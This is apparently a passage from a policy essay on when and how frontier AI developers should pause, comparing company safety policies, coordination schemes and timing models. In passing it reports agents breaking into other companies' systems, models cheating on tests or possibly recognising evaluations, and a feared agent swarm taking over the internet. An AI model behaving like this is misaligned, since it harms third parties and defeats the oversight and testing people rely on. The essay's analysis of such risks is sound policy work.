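If all the extra chips come from customers and the shares stay constant, safety gets 14.8% of compute and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. The risk falls to 51% if safety starts with more than a third of all compute and its share declines later, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

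Gan's main case favours taking the chips from customers, but Anthropic's accounts support taking them from research. Losing one percentage point of compute harms research less when research has a large share. Gan finds that above a research share of 64%, the chips should come from research regardless of what customers can use later. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users and the company's own staff, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, well below that threshold.

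The result also depends on how quickly the value of additional compute to customers falls. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of compute. If it levels off faster, as the estimates of demand for language models imply, taking chips from customers soon becomes very costly. On balance, under the model, Anthropic has more reason to take chips from capability research than from customers, but the answer for OpenAI is unclear.

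Gan's analysis is too limited to rely on heavily. He counts services rather than money, so he leaves out the revenue that pays for more chips. He represents the rival only as a one-year limit on delay. He also set the productivity of safety research to match a guess that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research is less than about a seventh as productive as that, customers should give up the chips even when they could use no more later.

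*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, suggests that delay is less wasteful than the idle-hardware figures indicate. Because compute keeps growing, a developer that starts late can follow its original research path with a smaller share of its chips. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts six weeks late needs about 43% of its compute, instead of 50%, to stay exactly six weeks behind schedule. That frees about 7% of its compute for safety work or customers for as long as the research continues.

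That paper also considers a much longer suspension, in which the developer first devotes all its compute to safety and then repeats the normal research path. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central guess, the version that keeps the monthly danger below a fixed limit with the least loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' service. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, customers lose 13% over five years and get nothing in the first two, while the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%.

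### Costs to everyone else

A developer's accounts omit what its customers lose beyond the price they paid. A business that saves $10 for each dollar it spends on a model loses $9 for each of those dollars when the model disappears, not counting the work of moving to another. The accounts also omit most of the danger that a suspension prevents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would bear only a tiny part of such a loss. A company that considers only its own accounts could therefore be too quick to suspend in some cases and too slow in others, though the second mistake seems much more likely when the danger is severe.

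People who defend computer systems can lose more from a suspended deployment than other customers, because their advantage over attackers is temporary. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months, so defenders who go six weeks without the closed model lose about a fifth of their lead over attackers who use open-weight models. A halt to training harms defenders less, because they keep their current model and wait longer for the next one.

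Letting a few vetted defenders keep using the model reduces this cost and takes little computing power, but it is appropriate only when the problem is a fault that outsiders could exploit. If the model itself might misuse its access, running it on the defenders' networks would be especially dangerous.

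## Commitments to pause and rivals who carry on

A developer that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that continue to train and sell models. Pausing under that pressure is easier if the developer has already decided, and told the public, what would make it pause. METR proposed in 2023 that developers put such rules in writing, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies that had done so. The three best-known policies differ a good deal on whether the developer would ever halt training, and all three now make some allowance for what competitors do.

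### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic adopted the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It required stronger safeguards for more capable models, grouped into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improved faster than it could meet the safety requirements. The second version, dated 15 October 2024, made the testing rules more flexible but kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

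Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

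The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Such a model could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended S-1 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

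In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but it may stop delaying sooner if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

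Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when pausing alone is hardest. Since only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is near. The pretraining delay it announced in November was therefore presumably voluntary. Anthropic had kept that option open, and clarified in version 3.1, on 2 April, that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

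Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded companies' safety commitments were worthless. The November delay suggests that last conclusion goes too far. But outsiders, including competitors, can't plan around a delay that the company is free not to make.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Outside experts must review the risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These experts can't block a decision. It can also take effect before they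 finish, because they may receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised on 15 April 2025, tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that meet a Critical standard.

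The halt thus lasts until OpenAI writes a standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains. Other clauses then require OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. This fits the halt clause if the new requirements counted as the missing standard, but someone who had read only the words "halt further development" would probably have expected a broader suspension.

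OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the time of the 2025 revision, had called the Critical threshold for cyber ability extremely high, but Astra met it less than 17 months later.

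OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is still some way off. OpenAI would have to build an AI researcher better than any human, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace, so Anthropic would reach it much sooner, but crossing it doesn't automatically trigger a halt.

The 2025 revision also relaxed the rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition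 prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since they can't both be the more protective one, but it lets the least careful developer determine how careful the others have to be.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. Once a model reaches such a level for misuse, Google DeepMind must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development.

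Google DeepMind's only condition on training concerns security. The company must protect the model's weights to a recommended standard or judge its existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This condition could halt training only over the risk of theft or tampering, and the company could avoid a halt by pointing to competitors with equally lax security.

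| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably careful | A Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | A critical capability level without adequate safeguards |
| Does training stop? | Yes, "as needed" | Yes, until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Only if security is inadequate |
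| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Allowance for rivals | The duty to delay ends when the lead does | Safeguards may fall to just above a rival's | Similar models with few safeguards make release more acceptable |

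In all three companies, the people who decide whether to pause are also responsible for the company's commercial success. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest changes, calls the new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders. At OpenAI, it isn't clear who prepares the advice for that decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

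### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic gives the standard argument for making a promise to pause conditional on what competitors do. If one developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument assumes that the developer that pauses loses its lead, that its rivals continue and are less careful, and that the total risk therefore rises.

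A developer that pauses loses some of its lead, but usually less than the length of the pause, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A company burns a lead when it slows down only as far as it can without falling behind. If it drops out, it accepts that others will pass it, though it can still do safety research for everyone's benefit. The loss of influence that worries Anthropic comes mainly from dropping out.

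Whether rivals continue depends on what prompted the pause. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and told Scientific American that Elon Musk would never slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). By September Musk had joined Altman and Amodei in calling for pacing. Calling for pacing is easier than doing it, but OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some training that summer, without any agreement, because incidents had alarmed them. A rival is much less likely to follow if the evidence of danger concerns only the other company's model, and it is even less likely that everyone would stop completely.

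Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each believe that their rivals are less careful, but at most one of them can be right. The events of July did not reflect well on Anthropic or OpenAI. The belief that a rival is less careful is more plausible when that rival publishes its model's weights, because it then can't withdraw a dangerous model.

Even if the first three assumptions hold, the conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that only the first extremely powerful AI matters, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful leader builds it and 30% if a rival does. If the leader has a 70% chance of being first, the total risk is 23% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 30%). If a pause lets the leader halve its own risk to 10%, the total falls as long as its chance of finishing first stays above 35%. If the pause only reduces the leader's risk to 18%, that chance has to stay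 above about 58%. Pausing unilaterally therefore makes sense for a company that knows how to use the time and would still have a good enough chance of finishing first, but it can do harm otherwise.

The calculation also leaves out dangers that don't depend on who finishes first. If a developer's agents are breaking into other companies' systems, suspending them stops that harm whatever competitors do.

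### Copying and theft

Rivals who continue during a pause may still slow down if they depend on the leader's work. Chinese developers learn from American models by training on their outputs and copying their methods, and they might also steal weights. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes much of China's progress as "drafting off" America's and concludes that the American lead is larger than it looks.

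If a follower gets a share c of its progress from the leader, delaying the leader by D days should eventually delay the follower by roughly c × D days, so the lead shrinks by about (1 − c) × D days. If c is one half, a six-week delay shortens the lead by about three weeks instead of six. Nobody has a good estimate of c, and it probably varies a lot between companies.

A pause by the leader may not slow followers immediately, because a follower that hasn't caught up with the published work can go on copying it for months. The effect also depends on what the leader suspends. Withholding a new model prevents competitors from training on its outputs, but if the leader only halts a training run, they can still use the outputs of models already on sale. If the company continues its research behind weak security, spies can still steal the results. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to level and neither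 depends much on copying the other, so a pause by one would do little to slow the other in this way.

### The American advantage in computing power

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes a different argument that the United States can slow down without falling behind China. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, a lead worth several years, while its lead in research is worth only a few months. Pacing here means running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while continuing to sell AI.

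Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and can do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly as if research speed rose with the square root of compute. On that assumption, the American company could match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its usual research compute and use the rest for safety and security.

If research did end up level, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China in its economy and armed forces. Parrack raises this to 17 times for a case in which China puts half its compute into research and the Americans match that amount. The arithmetic works if the Americans match it only once in total. If China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, they have 0.5 and 8.5 left after research, which is a ratio of 17. If four American companies each matched China's research compute separately,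 America would have 7 units left and the ratio would be 14.

Pacing might not slow a company down much. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. By the time he wrote, in October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But the August pauses led to better monitoring and security, which a company that slowed down voluntarily would also have had to build.

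Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies, as competitors, could not. If five American companies shared America's compute equally, each would have 1.8 times China's total. If China put half of its compute into one research project, an American company would have to use about 28% of its own on research to keep up. Under a cap of 15%, which Larsen and Dean have studied, it would have 54% as much research compute as the Chinese project. Pooling is therefore a serious problem for tight limits unless the American companies can share research too, though it doesn't defeat the case for moderate limits.

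Export controls on advanced chips might also fail while the United States is slowing down. If China tripled its compute and America's stayed the same, the American advantage would fall from ninefold to threefold. A buildup on that scale would take time and be hard to hide, so the United States could probably respond by relaxing its own limits, if it had kept the ability to speed up again.

Finally, the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. Having nine times as many AI workers would then offer some protection if the two countries' models were of similar quality, but much less if China's were far more capable.

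The argument is about a whole country. It offers little reassurance to a single American company that stops while its domestic competitors continue, because OpenAI has nothing like a ninefold advantage over Anthropic or Google.

### Pausing on condition that others do

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to.

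In his example, your country and a rival are racing to build superintelligence. If your country builds it and the rival doesn't, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the eventual world order is somewhere between what the two countries want. You therefore have a strong reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

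Under these risks, a country would rush while its rival waited only if it thought a world led by the rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one led by itself. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world led by the country has a value of 1, and a world led by the rival has a value of v. If the shared outcome is halfway between the last two, waiting together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 and rushing alone is worth 0.5, so waiting is better whenever v is above about 0.11.

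The result depends on both sides believing in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a government or company that thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless of any conditional promise to pause. Expectations also matter, because a company that announces that its competitors will never stop gives them a reason to continue.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a way for companies to pause together. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

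Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily, under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. They could all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. Or the law could require the tests and the pause. Events in the summer of 2026 were closest to the voluntary version. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and both suspended some work, but each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Nobody had agreed in advance which "related" work a company should stop after a competitor's failure.

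Anthropic's current policy contains a different sort of conditional promise, to be as careful as competitors who have shown that they are careful. If every company adopted only that clause, none would have to be careful first. Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids this problem by requiring the company with the dangerous model to stop first.

### From the call for brakes to the White House Accord

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic argued that people should be able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI if society and safety research needed time to catch up. It mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and thought all the leading companies would have to take part and be able to prove they had slowed. Scientific American reported that sceptics suspected the argument was a business strategy, since Anthropic had filed to sell shares days before.

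The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan among the signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text.

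The people who signed the letter did not promise to stop anything. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter asks for a way to slow AI development but does not call for anyone to use it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's reply, "They could just stop". He has a point about the executives who signed, several of whom could halt their own companies' training runs. But the signatories were asking for a way to make sure that others stop too, which they can't create alone.

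On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further, calling on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their statement has no legal force, and competitors who acted on it might be sued.

Amodei's plan, published the same month, has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical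 progress". The evaluators can report a broken promise, but the plan doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

He also warned that some coordination in the second step would be legally difficult without government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, though a company may decide on its own to produce less. Alaga and Schuett had considered antitrust law one of the main obstacles to coordinated pausing.

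On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

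The suit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing a joint pause, and perhaps even to avoid praising a competitor's pause. It doesn't require anyone to stop or continue, and it poses little threat to a company that pauses for its own reasons. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other.

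On 29 September companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures obliges a company to suspend a model. An auditor might find a reason to suspend one, but the company would still decide whether to do it, unless the new standards change that.

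### Who judges that a pause is due

A government could take the decision away from the companies by making them prove that it is safe to continue. The developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity with a model is acceptably safe. If outside auditors found it unconvincing, the developer would have to halt until it had dealt with their concerns. Carlsmith favours a rule of this kind for companies whose mistakes could kill everyone, and compares it to the safety cases that regulators already expect for nuclear power and commercial flight. Anthropic also recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' arguments are good enough.

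Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project calls this safety-case-based pacing and thinks it is the wrong approach for now. He objects partly that it focuses on the danger of deploying a particular model, when a company's research can also create danger if someone steals the methods and builds a harmful model with them. Even if auditors could perfectly identify harmful deployments, he argues, blocking only those would be a mistake. It might also leave too little margin to stop before a disaster.

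This objection seems right about a rule limited to deployment, but a government could write a broader one. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendations already call for a strong argument that neither thieves nor the company's own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe. A safety case could likewise cover a training run or a research programme. That would answer part of the objection, but it would also make the auditors' job considerably harder.

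Westover's more serious objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. He expects companies to go on taking the same risks, "but now with a stamp of approval". OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Astra illustrates the difficulty, because an auditor could reasonably read Astra's clean record as evidence either that it is safe or that it recognises tests.

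An auditor should arguably refuse when the evidence is this ambiguous, but that could result in a very long pause. Westover lists this as a danger too, because an adversary might build powerful AI first and the benefits of AI would come later. The lack of knowledge could therefore make the system far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the auditors. It also leaves room for favouritism, since two companies with equally safe models could get different verdicts.

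He raises two further problems, both about incentives. A competitor or foreign government will find it hard to believe a promise to stop once things become dangerous, whereas slowing down now is convincing because it requires a sacrifice. And if a bad test result can halt development, a company has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one, such as cyber evaluations. A regulator could reduce the second problem by making those tests compulsory.

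Westover would start with limits that don't require anyone to judge a particular model. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or stop using models made after January 2026 for that research. The government could also cap spending on research compute at 10% of its end-of-2026 level, or at zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and work on alignment, and governments would seek an international ban on AI development until people knew how to build powerful AI safely.

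Such limits are easier to audit than a safety case, but they would slow down safe models too. Someone would also eventually have to decide that it was safe to lift them, and Westover doubts auditors can make that kind of judgement today. He wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment while the limits are in force.

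## Pausing early or late

A company or government acting alone cannot pause for long. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. A single company usually has less time. A company or government that can pause for six months, for example, has to decide how capable AI should be when the pause begins.

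### The case for waiting

Researchers learn more from a pause if they have stronger models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models were cheating on tests and breaking into real computers, which gave researchers actual misbehaviour to study.

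Stronger models can do some of the safety work. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a month is also worth more near the end because people then have a clearer idea of what dangerous models look like and may have better opportunities to act on it.

Most of the danger may also come near the end of development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, without measuring it, that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of its capability scale, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three of 18 months. If that share is roughly right, a pause that ends before a developer reaches those levels adds time mostly where there is little danger.

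Developers could have used a pause in 2023 to improve their security, and governments could have used it to work out how to verify an agreement. Neither task needs a strong model. Amodei's objection to a pause then was that nobody would have known what to do with the time, and he is probably right about alignment research.

### The case for acting early

Anyone who plans to pause at the last safe moment has to recognise that moment in time. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that by the time everyone agrees it has arrived, more dangerous milestones may have passed. Some members would start aggressive pacing today, while others think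 that would be neutral or only slightly good.

Stopping also takes time. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents had done, and a government has to pass a law or reach an agreement before it can stop several companies. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like July's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a pause that takes six months to arrange could come too late.

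The risk of theft is a strong reason to slow down before a very capable model exists, because the developer can then finish its security work before there are weights worth stealing. The AI Futures Project points out that this could even give America a larger lead at the capability levels that matter, since China could not simply copy the resulting model.

A late pause also doesn't address dangers that arise before it. Gan compares early and late pauses in his paper on risk ceilings. Safety research done later may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated, but research done early protects every later model. How much a developer gains by waiting therefore depends on how quickly safety research improves as models improve, and nobody has measured that rate.

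Negotiations need to start early even if the pause comes late. *AI 2040*, the plan by Kokotajlo's team, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but not pause until 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts. This gap seems sensible because it gives inspectors years to set up their checks. But it helps only if dangerous models take that long to arrive, and in some of the AI Futures Project's own forecasts they arrive sooner.

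### Bostrom's argument for a short, late pause

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for pausing late. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so delaying it could lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

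His simplest calculation counts only the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. Suppose that is 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

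That is a choice between now and never. If safety work reduces the risk while people wait, the best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, waiting doesn't pay. For a risk that starts at 50%, it gives these results.

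| How much the risk falls each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait with little gain in safety, and if it goes very quickly, it is finished before the wait becomes long.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time, and summarises his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have it, he expects a "safety windfall", a few weeks or months of very rapid progress because they can test the AGI itself and use it to help them. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year and then slows down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point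 for some months or a few years. In some, it is also worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

Bostrom assumes the windfall, and a late pause follows almost automatically from that assumption. His pause also comes after the system exists but before it is fully deployed. The case of Mythos Preview showed that a model can cause trouble inside the company that built it, so the developer would have to keep such a system secure and away from ordinary research for the whole pause. If it can't, the windfall comes with considerable extra danger.

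Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to military projects or to less careful countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though he notes that leads are currently short. He does not think his models justify any particular policy.

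In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacked *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for leaving out future generations. He also thinks most people would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper expected people to quote it as general support for going faster, despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that he was not claiming it is correct to count only existing people. In his preface to the post, he said he had planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk too, but had set that aside.

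This omission greatly affects how long to pause, but matters less for when. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. If the windfall is real, someone who cares about future people has the same reason to pause late, but would want a longer pause. Speeding up beforehand is much harder to defend if future generations count, since Bostrom's main reason for hurrying is that people alive today are dying.

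### When a pause creates an overhang

An overhang is unused progress that developers can quickly put to use when a pause ends. It requires two conditions, although critics of pausing often treat it as inevitable.

The inputs to AI would usually keep growing while capability stands still, because companies have already ordered more chips and researchers go on finding better methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have 48% more computing power at the end of a six-month pause than at the start. A longer pause might slow the growth in inputs, because AI progress attracts much of the revenue, investment and talent that the growth depends on.

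Unused potential comes into use suddenly only if the restraint ends suddenly or developers find a way round it. If a government raises a limit on training gradually, the potential comes into use gradually too. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone who sets a limit to plan from the start how it will end.

Even when both conditions hold, developers probably won't catch up completely, because a training run of 10^28 operations goes better if the company learned from one of 10^27 a year earlier. Critics who say that a pause both wastes a developer's lead and creates an overhang can be partly right on both counts, but not fully right on both. If the developer can catch up fully with where it would have been, it loses no lead in the long run, and if it can't catch up at all, there is no overhang.

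Growing inputs can also undermine an international pause before it ends. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years in which both sides comply, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. Each side would then have less time to respond if the other cheated. Closer monitoring could make up for this, but eventually it would cost more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, that happens after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and both are shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040*.

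The AI Futures Project accepts that the chips that accumulate during an international pause could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Starting the pause early makes this worse, because much of the time the agreement can last will have passed before AI reaches the levels the pause was meant for.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model starts at level 0 and gains one level a month. Suppose also that levels 10 to 14 are critical, meaning that models in this range are dangerous but researchers can also learn the most from them. Without a pause, the developer enters this range in month 10 and leaves it in month 14.

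Now suppose it pauses for six months. Capability stays the same, but potential, the level it could reach with the chips and methods it has by then, grows at half speed and ends up three levels ahead. When the pause ends, capability rises two levels a month and potential rises one, so capability gains six levels in the three months it takes to catch up. Both then rise one level a month.

If the pause starts at level 0, it ends in month 6. Capability catches up with potential at level 6 in month 9, well below the critical range, and the developer then crosses the range at normal speed. If the pause starts at level 8, it ends in month 14 with potential at 11. Capability doesn't catch up until level 14, so the developer crosses the entire critical range at double speed. If the pause starts at level 12, the developer has already spent two months in the range. It stays at level 12 for six more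 months, then covers the last two levels of the range in one month.

| Pause begins at | Enters the critical range | Leaves it | Time in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 10 | Month 14 | 4 months |
| Level 0 | Month 13 | Month 17 | 4 months |
| Level 8 | Month 15 | Month 17 | 2 months |
| Level 12 | Month 10 | Month 19 | 9 months |

Pausing at level 8 is worse than not pausing if only months inside the critical range count, because it loses two of them. But it also adds five months before the range, which have some value. Let a month before the range be worth w times as much as a month inside it. Pausing at level 8 is then better than not pausing if w is above 0.4, and pausing at level 12 is better than pausing at level 8 unless w is above 1.4. A government that mainly needs time to write laws might put w that high, but an alignment researcher probably wouldn't.

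The result also depends on how fast potential grows during the pause.

| Growth of potential during the pause | Pause at level 0 | Pause at level 8 | Pause at level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Half speed | 4 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| Full speed | 3 months | 2 months | 9 months |

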